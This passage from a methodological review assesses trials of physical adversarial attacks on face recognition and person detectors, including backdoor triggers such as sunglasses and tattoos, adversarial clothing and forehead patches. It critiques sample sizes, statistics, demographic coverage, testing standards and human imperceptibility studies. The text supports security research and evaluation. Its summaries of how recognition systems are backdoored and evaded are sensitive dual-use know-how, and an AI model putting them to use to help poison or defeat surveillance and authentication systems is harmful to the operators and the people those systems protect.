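The researchers then adapted three existing face recognition networks to the ten volunteers. They made each volunteer the target in turn and averaged the results. In each run, a quarter of the training photographs showed the trigger and were labelled with the target's name. The table gives the percentage of the remaining trigger photographs that each network labelled as the target. Networks without a backdoor did so about 10% of the time, as one would expect with ten people to choose from.

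| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| Sunglasses | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Temporary tattoo, outline | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| White tape | 98 | 81 | 95 |
| Bandana | 98 | 98 | 99 |
| Clip-on earrings | 69 | 85 | 58 |

Wenger and colleagues write that every object except the earrings succeeded more than 90% of the time, although white tape reached only 81% on DenseNet. Earrings did slightly better than tape on that network, but with earrings as the trigger, the network's accuracy on people not wearing them fell to 63%, so whoever ran the system would probably notice a problem.

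The earrings did worse than the tattoos, which were about as small, and the researchers suspected that location was the reason. They moved the earrings around the photographs by computer, trained new models for each position, and found that the attack weakened as the earrings moved away from the centre of the face. On VGG16, earrings placed on the face succeeded 99% of the time. Moving the sunglasses off the face lowered their success rate from 99% to 81%, and the bandana's fell from 98% to 72%. Maps of the image regions that influenced the model's decisions also supported this explanation. A face recognition network relies mainly on the middle of the face, so it is slow to learn to connect a name with something that hangs beside the face.

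By testing seven objects, the team found a condition that the attack depends on, which they could then check by experiment. If they had tested only sunglasses, they might have concluded that any object would work.

The trial is weaker evidence about other wearers. The same ten people appear in the training and test photographs, so the success rates are for new pictures of faces the system was trained on. This fits the threat model, in which the attacker has photographs of people the system already recognizes, but it leaves open how well the trigger would work on a stranger. With only one Black volunteer, the trial also can't support comparisons between ethnic groups. The published averages are taken across target names, so they don't show how success varied between wearers.

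The researchers also tested a weaker attacker, who could tamper only with the volunteers' pictures. They added 65 public figures to the model and used a public figure as the target. The attack still succeeded every time with sunglasses, but its success rate with white tape fell to 68%.

### More recent trials

*Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022) addresses a weakness of earlier adversarial shirts, which lose their effect when the wearer turns and the camera sees only part of the pattern. The researchers designed a repeating texture, any section of which was meant to work, and a tailor made it into clothes. Three people wore them, two men and a woman aged 21 to 26. Each wearer turned in a slow circle two metres from the camera, once indoors and once outdoors, which gave 192 frames per garment. An ethics committee at Tsinghua University in Beijing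 approved the recruitment and the procedures.

Averaged over nine confidence thresholds, the dress hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 89% of frames, the T-shirt in 77% and the skirt in 29%. Clothes in random colours hid the wearer in 9%. The researchers attribute the differences to how much of the texture the camera can see. The trial supports this comparison fairly well, because all three participants wore the different garments under similar conditions. But three wearers are too few to show whether the dress would hide a much taller, heavier or older person equally often.

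Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, tested a grey forehead patch with the same pattern for every wearer. Their program built the pattern from blurred spots, at each step trying a batch of random spots and keeping the one that most reduced the similarity score from ArcFace, a widely used face recognition model. It needed only the scores, not knowledge of the model's structure. Ten participants walked towards a camera while moving their heads slightly, for 60 seconds indoors and 60 seconds outdoors. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames, depending on the light and on which database of strangers it searched. FaceNet, which was not used to design the patch, misidentified them in 92% to 99%.

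Surprisingly, the patch did better against FaceNet, the model it was not designed for. This may be because FaceNet seems to be sensitive to many things on the forehead, not only optimised patterns. In the digital tests, when the researchers covered the forehead with a strip of somebody else's forehead, FaceNet failed to match 68% of the pairs of LFW photographs, while ArcFace failed on only 6%. The physical results include no figures for the same ten people with a bare forehead or an ordinary patch, so they do not show how much of the 92% to 99% comes from the pattern. Kaznacheev and colleagues call for more testing across demographic groups. Their list of limitations also describes the trial as indoor, which conflicts with their outdoor results.

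In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) displayed patches on a smartphone held near the user's mouth instead of printing them. Each patch was computed from the user's own photograph and was meant to stop a camera from recognising someone it had on file. The researchers computed the patches on three public face recognition models and tested them on a commercial camera whose software they could not inspect. Three women and two men took part. For each of five methods, every participant tried five patches five times each, giving 125 trials per method.

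The two versions of the new attack succeeded in 56% and 48% of trials, and three older methods in 24% to 28%. The comparison is informative because the same five people tried every method on the same camera. The researchers conclude that their attack can "reliably" dodge recognition, which overstates a success rate of about half. They report that a blank screen or a random pattern does not protect the user, but give no rates. This control is important because the object covers part of the face. They report the participants' gender and mention no ethics approval.

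It is hard to say whether practice has improved since the review. Eight trials from 2020 onwards, including several on masks, make-up and face paint, had 2, 3, 5, 10, 10, 20, 20 and 30 wearers. Their median was 10, against 4 for the six known samples in the review. But the largest trial dates from 2021, and those with two and five wearers date from 2025 and 2026. Neither group of papers is a systematic sample, so these numbers cannot show a trend. Reporting also varies. Some teams now name an ethics committee and give ages or ethnicity, which none or few of the seven did, while others still give only the number of men and women.

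### Whether ordinary people can apply the attack

In several of these trials, a trained person applied the attack. A make-up artist copied the computer's designs in the 2021 make-up study, and painters applied the patterns for *Adversarial Camouflage*. Someone who downloads a pattern has to apply it without that help, and small mistakes may matter. Thys and colleagues noticed that their patch had to be positioned correctly on the body. Nearly all of the forehead patch's effect came from a strip just above the eyebrows, so a patch that doesn't cover this strip would have little effect.

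In *Adversarial Doodles*, Nara and Matsui (2023) tested how well people can copy an attack by hand. Their program searched for one or three thin black curves that would make an image classifier mislabel a picture. Three small circles, for example, made the classifier label a helicopter as an aeroplane. The program randomly shifted and distorted the curves while optimising them, to allow for inexact copying.

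Twenty people aged 32 to 68 then copied the curves onto the pictures with their own computers and tablets, mostly in Microsoft Paint. They received only doodles that had worked when the computer drew them. Of these 535 doodles, 426 (about 80%) still worked when people copied them. Copies with three curves worked somewhat more often (81%) than copies with one (74%). In a further experiment, far fewer copies worked when the program had optimised the curves without random distortions.

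This is decent evidence that untrained people can reproduce a simple attack if its designer has allowed for their errors. But the task was easy, because the participants drew on a flat, still picture with the correct version on a screen in front of them. Drawing on one's own face in a mirror is harder, and the face moves afterwards. Nara and Matsui propose hand-drawn attacks on physical objects as future work.

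A designer can also reduce what the wearer has to get right. The 2022 texture doesn't have to be positioned precisely, because any part of it should work, and a shirt takes no skill to put on. The wearer must still know not to cover the pattern, for example by folding her arms. Xu and colleagues found that their attack could fail when a hand hid enough of the shirt's pattern. To find out how well an attack works in ordinary use, researchers would have to give people the materials and instructions, let them use the attack unsupervised, and count the failures along with the successes.

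### One success and the people who rely on it

Designers of attacks can answer much of this criticism by saying that they need to show only that an attack can succeed. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, describes this as the usual standard in the field. Reviewers expect a defence to hold across many models, datasets and attackers, whereas "attack claims need only be existential". Zhang objects that this makes attacks easier to publish than defences. He counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers in the citations of 16 overview papers.

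There are still good reasons for the standard. One recorded success is enough to warn a system's owner. A real attacker can pick the accomplice on whom a pair of printed glasses works best, and can practise at home if she has access to the model. Recruiting a large and varied group would delay the warning without changing its content. It would also expose more people to whatever risk the attack carries, which is why the infrared team kept their trial small.

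This supports the claim that the attack can work. It doesn't support a claim that the attack works reliably or for anyone who wears it, or a success rate that doesn't state which group of people it covers. Even the system's owner needs some idea of how often the attack works to decide which weakness to repair first, and Zhang argues that tests under favourable conditions make threats look worse than they are.

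The rate matters far more to a protester who wears a patterned shirt past a police camera, because she cannot send a more suitable wearer in her place. She needs to know how often the shirt fails for people like her, at the distances and angles at which the camera will film her, against the software the police use. The shirt also leaves her face uncovered, so hiding from a program that detects bodies may not hide her from one that recognises faces.

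Xu and colleagues found that a shirt hid its wearers in 57% of frames on average. If this holds for every wearer, a camera that films someone for several seconds will very probably detect them in some of the frames. If the shirt instead hides 57% of wearers in every frame and the others in none, a wearer has a better than even chance of staying hidden throughout, and could find out which group they belong to by testing the shirt at home with similar software. Because the average is the same in both cases, only separate results for each wearer would distinguish them, and a trial with one wearer cannot show how much people differ.

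The protester is also the one who suffers if the shirt doesn't work. An intruder whose glasses fail to get him through a locked door can see that it stays shut, and may be able to walk away and try again. The protester can't tell from the camera whether the shirt worked, and may learn that it failed only when the police contact her.

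## How many people a trial needs, and which people

An attack that works on every wearer in a trial may still fail on many other people. If the researchers drew the wearers at random from the group that the claim covers, then the more wearers they test without a failure, the lower the failure rate they can rule out.

### What a perfect result rules out

Suppose that the attack fails on a share *p* of the group. The chance that it works on all *n* people in a random sample is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

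*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true failure rate were higher than this, a sample of *n* people would include at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| People tested, with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

An attack that works every time on one wearer could still fail on 95% of people. In the backdoor trial with ten volunteers and seven everyday objects, sunglasses worked in every test photograph on two of the three networks. Even if the volunteers had been a random sample, sunglasses could still fail on a quarter of people.

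Showing with 95% confidence that an attack fails on fewer than 5% of people takes 59 people and no failures. A trial that allows one failure needs 93 people, and one that allows two needs 124. Showing that the attack works on at least 90% of people takes 29 people with no failures, or 46 with one. Researchers have to set the number of people in advance, because the confidence level no longer holds if they keep recruiting until the result looks good. They also have to decide how many frames or attempts must go wrong before the attack counts as having failed on a person.

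*Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), an international standard from ISO/IEC, includes two rules of thumb for larger tests. Under the Rule of 3, the upper limit on the error rate after *n* independent trials without an error is about 3/*n*, so 300 such trials support a claim that the error rate is 1% or less. Under the Rule of 30, a tester needs at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed one. If an attack fails on about 10% of people, a tester would need about 300 wearers to see 30 failures, and could then place the failure rate between about 7% and 13%.

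### Why repeated trials add so little

Most researchers collect many trials from each wearer because another photograph takes almost no effort, but repeated trials on the same person add little new evidence. If printed glasses fool a camera on a woman with a narrow face, they will probably fool the same camera on her again a minute later, because both trials share her face, the fit of the frames, and usually the room and the print.

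The correlation ρ measures how alike two trials on the same person are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than trials on different people, and 1 if all trials on one person end the same way. With *m* trials per person, the variance of the average success rate is larger than it would be with independent trials by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Dividing the total number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would provide the same information. The table shows this number for 5 people with 25 trials each, which is what Leonenkova and colleagues used for each method when they tested patches on a phone screen.

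| ρ | Design effect | Independent trials that 125 trials are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 125 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 37 |
| 0.3 | 8.2 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 10 |
| 1 | 25 | 5 |

If ρ is 0.5, the 125 trials on five people give about as much information as 10 independent trials. Suppose 56% of the 125 succeeded. Treating them as independent would give a 95% interval of 47% to 65%. Accounting for the design effect widens it to roughly 25% to 87%, and even that is too narrow with only five people. More trials on the same people would hardly narrow the interval, because at this ρ five people can't provide more information than 10 independent trials. Spreading the 125 trials over 25 people would provide as much information as about 42 independent trials.

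The value of 0.5 is an assumption. To estimate ρ, researchers need each wearer's success rate, which few of the trials described so far give. Imagine that the five wearers had 24, 20, 14, 8 and 4 successes in their 25 trials, an average of 56%. When everyone makes the same number of attempts, ISO/IEC calculates the variance of the average from the spread between people:

*v* = Σ(*rᵢ* − *r̄*)² / (*n*(*n* − 1))

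Here *rᵢ* is one person's success rate, *r̄* is the average and *n* is the number of people. For the imaginary wearers, *v* is 0.0218. The variance would be about 0.0020 if the 125 trials were independent, so the design effect is about 11 and ρ is about 0.4. An estimate from five people is very uncertain, which is another reason to publish each wearer's results, so that later researchers can pool them to plan trials.

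There is good reason to expect ρ to be well above 0, because even without an attack, recognition systems fail to match some people far more often than others. Biometric researchers call these hard-to-match people "goats". A goat might evade recognition with almost any pattern, while the same pattern might do little for someone the system recognises easily.

Repeated attempts by the same person are still useful. ISO/IEC notes that finding a new participant costs much more than another attempt by an existing one, so several attempts per person often give a more accurate result than single attempts by slightly more people for the same money. The benefit comes mainly from the first few attempts. With a ρ of 0.5, five attempts by each of five people give about as much information as 8 independent trials, and twenty more attempts per person add the equivalent of little more than one trial in total.

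### The price of comparing groups

Finding out whether an attack works better on one group than on another takes far more people than estimating its average. If the success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the chance of reporting a difference when none exists. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which is called its power. Distinguishing a 90% success rate from a 70% rate takes about 60 people per group, and distinguishing 90% from 80% takes about 200.

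More groups mean more comparisons and more chances of a false positive. Four groups make six pairs, and a strict correction for six comparisons raises the number of people needed in the 90% and 70% example to about 90 per group, or 360 in all. Repeated trials per person can reduce that number, but by at most half if ρ is 0.5.

None of the trials with wearers described so far comes near these numbers. The 20 participants in *Adversarial Camouflage* came from four broad ethnic groups, so even an equal split would have put only five in each. A trial with ten people per group has about one chance in five of detecting the difference between 90% and 70%. If such a trial finds no significant difference, the attack may still work much better on one group. To show that an attack works about equally well on two groups, researchers need an equivalence test, which requires them to state beforehand the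 largest difference they will ignore.

A small sample can still be useful if it is varied, because it can expose very large failures. If an attack fails on 90% of the people in some group, testing two of them gives a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure, but a sample with nobody from that group has no chance of showing the problem.

### Why size cannot repair a convenience sample

The calculations so far assume random sampling. Researchers who test an attack on themselves and their friends have a convenience sample instead. Recruiting more people in the same way reduces random error but not the bias from how they were chosen.

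Suppose that a shirt hides 90% of slim people and 50% of heavy people, and that half of its potential wearers are slim and half are heavy. Its true success rate is 70%. A laboratory that recruits nine slim volunteers for every heavy one should expect to find 86%. If it tests ten people and the shirt hides nine, the 95% interval runs from about 55% to almost 100%, which includes the true rate. If it tests a thousand and the shirt hides 860, the interval narrows to 84% to 88% and excludes the true rate.

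The laboratory could correct this by counting the heavy volunteers' results more in the average, but only if it had recorded everyone's build and tested enough heavy people. No such correction is possible for a characteristic that nobody thought to record. According to ISO/IEC, once a biometric test is large enough, bias in the choice of people or surroundings causes more error than the limited number of people does.

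The right sample depends on who would use the attack. For tools against surveillance, Albert and colleagues recommend including people disproportionately affected by surveillance, such as Black people, trans and non-binary people, and sex workers. They also ask for variation in height, weight, body shape, mobility and vision where these are relevant. A diverse sample makes sense for a shirt offered to protesters, but it matters less for an attack on a locked door, because an intruder can choose whichever person the attack works best for.

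Researchers should also keep people who helped develop an attack out of its test. ISO/IEC bars anyone whose biometric data was used to develop or tune a recognition system from taking part in that system's test. The same reasoning applies to a pattern meant to work for everyone, since it may work better on the faces used to design it. It does not apply to a pattern computed separately for each wearer, because the wearer's own photographs are part of the attack.

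### Whether bodies matter

Face recognition makes ordinary errors at different rates in different groups, but this does not show whether an attack works equally well on them. For example, a system might recognise 99% of one group and 80% of another without an attack, and 10% of both with it. The attack's success rate would be 90% in both groups, even though it lowered recognition by 89 percentage points in the first and 70 in the second. Researchers have to test every group with and without the attack to separate its effect from ordinary errors.

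A trial of any object that covers part of the face also needs an ordinary version of that object, without the adversarial pattern. *Fairness Under Cover* (2024) tested recognition models on pictures of partly covered faces, with no attack involved. The rates of false and missed matches both varied more between ethnic groups than they had with uncovered faces. If a trial of printed glasses found a similar difference between groups, the cause might be the frames and not the pattern on them.

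The choice of measure also affects whether a system appears fair. In the same study, some summary measures of fairness improved when the faces were covered. This can happen with measures based on ratios. If the error rates for two groups rise from 1% and 3% to 10% and 20%, the ratio between them falls from three to two, even though the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 10.

Most direct evidence on attack success by group comes from stored images. *FairDeFace* (2025) tested methods that alter a photograph so that software cannot recognise the person in it. Most methods protected Black people least, but one worked worst for White and Indian people, and two others worked worst for Asian people. Nearly all the methods worked less well for men than for women. One possible reason for these differences is that faces a model recognises reliably are harder to disguise. In two of the datasets,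 the recognition models verified Black people at the highest rates when the photographs were unaltered. But this explanation can't account for the results for Asian men, for whom both recognition and protection were poor.

This is fairly good evidence that digital dodging can work better for some people than for others. It does not show that face paint or a printed mask would have the same weaknesses, because their success also depends on how the material looks on skin and how it fits the face.

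The evidence on impersonation is much weaker. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested whether altered images could make AI models mistake one public figure for another. Attacks succeeded 62% of the time when both people were White, and equally often when both were South Asian. When either person was Black, the average success rate was at most 29% for any pairing of groups. But these comparisons involved only three White, three Black and two South Asian figures, so the South Asian result depends on one pair of people, attacked in both directions. The paper warns that the groups are too small for statistical conclusions and that pose, camera angle and composition may explain the differences.

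*FIDA* (2026) tested a backdoor attack on a dataset with five racial categories and found that its success varied somewhat across them. People may also set off a backdoor's trigger by accident. The trigger's appearance, and how often people already carry something like it, may vary with age, gender expression, skin tone and cultural practice, so some groups may set it off by accident more often than others. The study did not measure how often people triggered the model by accident.

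Physical trials provide very little evidence about how results vary between people. In the Luxembourg face-paint trial, recognition was slightly better with glasses on, but the number of extra photographs implies that only eight people had glasses. That is too few for a reliable estimate, though the difference is worth testing in another trial. Measurements of how an attack's success varies with the wearer's body shape, age or hair are hard to find. A shirt pattern may stretch differently on a large body, and a fringe may hide part of a forehead patch, but without measurements the size of these effects is unknown.

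Spoof detection software checks whether a camera sees a living person or a fake. *Demographic Bias in Presentation Attack Detection of Iris Recognition Systems* (2020) describes itself as the first analysis of demographic bias in such software. It compared men and women, using attacks on iris scanners such as printed images and patterned contact lenses. *Race Bias Analysis of Bona Fide Errors in face anti-spoofing* (2022) reports that the 2020 study found women would be less protected.

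The iris study also distinguishes a difference between two groups' software scores from a difference in their error rates at a particular threshold. This distinction is useful for wearable attacks too, because two groups may have different similarity scores but equal success rates if the threshold is far from both groups' scores. A difference in success rates may then appear only when the operator changes the threshold.

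*Race Bias Analysis of Bona Fide Errors in face anti-spoofing* describes the literature on bias in face spoof detection as sparse. One competition tested detectors across ethnic groups. A large commercial assessment measured how often the software wrongly rejected real people, which reflects inconvenience to honest users, not the success of an attack. *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024) also notes that most work on fairness concerns recognition. It summarises a 2022 study by Fang and colleagues, who concluded that both demographic and other factors can affect the fairness of face spoof detection.

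Even strong findings about spoof detection would not show how much the wearer's characteristics affect a wearable attack. A printed photograph or fake iris copies another person's features, so that person's characteristics may matter more than those of the person presenting it. A shirt or face paint puts the pattern on the wearer's own body.

### What the testing standards require

The 2021 standard covers ordinary use and excludes error rates for people who deliberately try to subvert the system (ISO/IEC, 2021). Its rules about participants would still improve most trials of wearable attacks. Testers must report the number of people, visits and attempts, how they recruited participants, whom they excluded, the participants' demographics and amount of training, and how closely the group matches the intended users. They must also estimate the uncertainty of their results, but they need not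 report it.

Several other ISO/IEC rules apply directly to tests of attacks. When participants try several devices, ISO/IEC asks testers to randomise the order, because people get used to the task. Randomising would also help when wearers try several patterns. Testers may discard samples only under criteria they set beforehand, and must report how many they discarded. The number of attempts should match real use, because a person's first attempt may go worse than later ones.

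For cameras that record people without their cooperation, participants should ideally behave as if they don't know when they are being recorded. ISO/IEC suggests collecting pictures over a long period and using radio tags to identify the people in them. In attack trials, by contrast, wearers usually walk towards a camera or turn in front of it when a researcher asks.

The standard ends with a list of factors that could serve as a checklist for wearable attacks, including skin tone, beards, hairstyle, cosmetics, glasses, height, heel height and wheelchair use. In one of its examples, testers of a face recognition system found it almost impossible to enrol people wearing glasses, so they asked them to take the glasses off and recorded how many did. Researchers who test printed frames face a similar problem with volunteers who cannot see without their own glasses. If they turn these volunteers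 away, their success rate does not cover people who depend on glasses.

ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) is a separate standard for presentation attacks, in which someone presents an object or an altered body part to the sensor to interfere with the system. Examples include wearing printed glasses or face paint in front of a face recognition camera. The standard does not seem to cover a patterned shirt that hides people from a person detector, because the detector does not identify anyone.

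The attack standard groups attack objects into "species", which are objects made by the same method from different people's features. Testers rate each species separately and do not apply its error rate to another, because attackers can choose which species to use. In an example from ISO/IEC, one system detects every attack from nine of ten species and none from the tenth, for an average of 90%, while another detects 85% of attacks from each species. An attacker who learns about the tenth species can defeat the first system every time, so that system may be less secure despite its better average.

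The standard has separate measures for dodging. For a system that checks one claimed identity, testers count how often it rejects a person who is hiding their features. For a system that searches a database, they count how often the person's own record is missing from the results or, depending on the intended use, how often the search returns nobody at all. If a search returned only someone else's record, the wearer would succeed by the first count and fail by the second, so a paper about dodging has to state which one it uses.

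According to the ISO/IEC standard, an error rate above zero for a species proves only that the attack can succeed, and a more skilled tester might get a different rate. A standard test of an attack therefore supports what this report calls an existence claim. The number of presentations needed grows in proportion to the number of species, and the uncertainty for each species depends on how many objects and people the testers use. The characteristics of the person presenting the object can also affect the result, according to the standard.

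The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login technology, has turned these principles into pass marks. Under its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), laboratories test six types of simpler attack and eight types of more demanding attack. The acceptance rate for each type must stay below a threshold, so a product cannot make up for a weakness against one type by doing well against the others. *Biometrics Requirements* (2024) includes rules on the number, age, gender and skin tone of the people in spoofing tests.

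The number of people in a trial is a compromise, partly because of the cost of certification. According to the revision history in FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2023), a 2021 change cut the number of people enrolled for spoofing tests from 25 to 15 and raised the number of more demanding attack types from six to eight. The history also gives thresholds of 15% and 7% for two levels of certification. If one type of attack failed against all 25 people, the 95% upper limit on the share of people it would work against is 11%. With 15 people, the limit is 18%, which is above both thresholds.

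Testing many patterns on few wearers makes sense for a company that wants to know whether its product has a serious weakness, since an untested type of attack may be a bigger danger than an imprecise success rate for a tested one. Researchers who claim that one pattern works for most people need to test few patterns on many wearers instead.

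## Rating studies of whether people notice the attack

Some attacks also depend on nobody noticing them, and many papers claim that their changes are imperceptible or at least look natural. This claim is about what people perceive, but the papers often support it only with a number computed from the images.

### Distances and quality scores

The usual number is a pixel distance. If δᵢ is the change to the *i*-th pixel value, the distance is

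‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 2, this is ordinary geometric distance. As *p* grows, the biggest changes count more, and when *p* is infinite, written L∞, the distance is the largest change to any single value. An L∞ limit of 8/255 means that no pixel value changes by more than 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

Unlike people, this formula treats all pixels alike. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that a slight rotation produces a large distance although hardly anyone would notice it, and that removing a few important edges can change what people see while producing only a small distance. In a behavioural experiment, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several distances with people's judgements of when two images become just noticeably different. None matched those judgements, and the closest, the distance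 with *p* = 3, still showed a lot of variation.

Two attacks can also stay within the same limit and look quite different. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) showed ten participants 40 images each, ten from each of four attacks, all limited to 16 steps out of 255. The researchers told participants that half the images were altered, when all of them were, and had them pick the 20 that looked most altered. Participants picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. These figures rank the attacks, but they do not measure how often people miss the changes, because everyone had to pick exactly half the images and so the four rates were bound to average about 50%.

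Image-quality scores are meant to match human vision more closely. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, lists the common ones and notes that researchers only sometimes test on people. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images, and LPIPS compares how a neural network represents them. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, collected human ratings of adversarial images to check fifteen such scores against them. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) provides some support for LPIPS. It tested seven kinds of attack at three strengths each, and LPIPS correlated well with how easily people spotted the changes. Establishing this still required human judgments, and the result may not hold for other kinds of attack.

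### How SCOOTER tests an attack

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, set out a standard procedure for testing imperceptibility on people and applied it to six attacks. All six are "unrestricted", which means that they do not limit the pixel distance. They recolour a picture or redraw parts of it, and depend on the result looking natural. Under the team's definition, an altered image *x′* is imperceptible if

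|E[R(*x′*)] − E[R(*x*)]| ≤ Δ

where R is a person's rating of how real an image looks, E is the average, *x* is an original image and Δ is a tolerance. The altered images only have to look about as real as the originals, which may themselves be grainy or badly lit.

Participants worked online, on their own computers. They first took a colour vision test with five pictures, most of which hid a digit among coloured dots. Anyone who made a mistake could not continue, because people with poor colour vision would make recolouring attacks seem harder to notice than they are. Participants then read about common alterations, such as filters, odd colours and unnaturally sharp edges, and had to identify the altered image in at least five of six pairs. The researchers made these alterations by hand in a photo editor so that participants would not learn what any particular attack looks like.

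Each participant then rated 106 images, one at a time, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) through 0 (unsure) to +2 (definitely real). Fifty were real photographs, fifty were altered by one of the attacks, and six were attention checks. Three of the checks were badly corrupted pictures, and the other three contained a written instruction to choose a certain answer. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more checks. The software chose the images at random, so a participant might see an altered image without seeing its original, as most real observers would.

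In all, 346 people gave usable ratings: 74 for the first attack, 61 each for the next two, and 50 each for the last three. SemAdv, cAdv and NCF change an image's colours. DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA use diffusion models, the kind of program behind many image generators. The target was an image classifier trained to resist small pixel changes. The last column shows how many of the 2,966 photographs each attack turned into an image that fooled this classifier, and participants saw only the successful images.

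| Attack | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Gap | Success against the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 14% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 31% |
| NCF | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 92% |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 45% |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 8% |
| ACA | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 43% |

None of the six attacks met the standard for imperceptibility, for which Fazlija and colleagues set a tolerance of 0.2 points. AdvPP had the smallest gap, but it was still more than five times the tolerance. AdvPP also rarely fooled the classifier, while NCF nearly always did and was the most obvious to people. However, attacks that fooled the classifier more often were not always more noticeable. ACA succeeded three times as often as SemAdv and had a slightly smaller gap.

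Participants gave real photographs clearly lower ratings in the AdvPP study than in the studies of colour attacks, and they took about two seconds longer over each image. Subtle alterations apparently made people doubt ordinary pictures too, so a mean rating for altered images means little without one for real images from the same raters.

### Testing for sameness

A rating study that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one, like the comparisons between groups of wearers. Suppose people can pick out the altered image in a pair 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. A study with 20 independent judgements would still find no significant difference from guessing about 87% of the time.

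*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) nevertheless concludes that its faintest changes are "visually indistinguishable in practice" because volunteers performed at chance level on them. *AUV-Fusion* (2025), which used 100 volunteers and 50 pairs of images, likewise treats a score near 0.5 as a sign that people cannot tell the images apart. Either conclusion may be right, but it needs an equivalence test to support it.

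Fazlija and colleagues ran one on their ratings. Let *D* be the mean rating of real images minus the mean rating of altered ones, and SE its standard error, which measures how much *D* would vary by chance between studies. The method, known as two one-sided tests, computes

*t*₁ = (*D* + 0.2) / SE and *t*₂ = (*D* − 0.2) / SE

The first test has to show that *D* is above −0.2 and the second that it is below +0.2, each at the 5% significance level. An attack passes only if both tests succeed, which means the 90% confidence interval for *D* lies entirely between −0.2 and +0.2. The team takes the standard error from a statistical model that allows for differences in how suspicious people are and how odd the pictures look.

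For AdvPP, *D* is 0.587 − (−0.519) = 1.106. AdvPP passes the first test, with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻²³, but this shows only that people did not find the altered images much more real than the real ones. A p-value that small implies a standard error of at most about 0.13, so the 90% interval for *D* runs from roughly 0.9 to 1.3 at its widest, which is entirely above 0.2. AdvPP fails the second test, with a p-value of 1.000, and therefore fails overall.

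Failing an equivalence test does not prove a difference. If an attack had a *D* of 0.1 and a standard error of 0.1, an ordinary test would find no significant difference and the equivalence test would also fail, so the only fair conclusion would be that the study needs more raters. If the standard error were 0.04, the same *D* would pass the equivalence test and also differ significantly from zero, so people would notice something, but less than the margin allows. Fazlija and colleagues write as though the failed tests themselves showed that people can spot the six attacks, but the evidence for this is the size of the gaps, along with second p-values that all round to 1.

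The margin of 0.2 is harder to justify. The researchers drew 50 million groups of 50 participants from each of their first three studies and recorded each group's mean rating of real images. The widest range was 0.75 to 1.11, or about 0.18 either side of the middle, which they rounded up to 0.2. The margin therefore reflects how much ratings of real images vary with the choice of raters, not how much suspicion would thwart an attacker. This doesn't affect the six results, since every attack would have failed even with a margin of 1, but it could decide the result for a better attack.

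The results also depend on the target and the task. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), which introduced cAdv, reported its own study, in which 598 online workers rated two attacks. They saw an altered and an unaltered image together for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. They chose cAdv's image 47.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If the 6,000 or more judgements were independent, the 90% interval would be about 46.5% to 48.7%. People would then have done slightly better than guessing, because the interval excludes 50%, but all of it would be within five percentage points of 50%.

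SCOOTER's participants gave cAdv's images a mean rating of −1.67, close to "definitely modified". One likely reason is the hardened classifier, which forces an attack to make bigger changes. Participants could also look for as long as they liked, and the instructions told them that unnatural colouring counts as a modification. The screening, which favours people who are good at spotting alterations, may explain some of the difference, but cAdv's mean rating barely changed, from −1.67 to −1.65, when Fazlija and colleagues added seven people who had found only four of the six practice alterations.

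### Replacing the raters

The team also asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to rate every image on the same scale with similar instructions. Rating a full set of images this way would cost about $5, compared with about £215 for a study with people. GPT-4o recognised 96% of the real photographs as real. The table compares its ratings of altered images with people's. The last column gives the rank correlation between people's ratings of individual images and TOPIQ, the automatic quality score that agreed with them most consistently.

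| Attack | Mean rating by people | Mean rating by GPT-4o | Rated as modified by GPT-4o | Correlation of TOPIQ with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89% | 0.46 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90% | −0.06 |
| NCF | −1.69 | −1.50 | 95% | 0.13 |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | −1.51 | 89% | 0.27 |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.50 | 29% | 0.10 |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61% | 0.14 |

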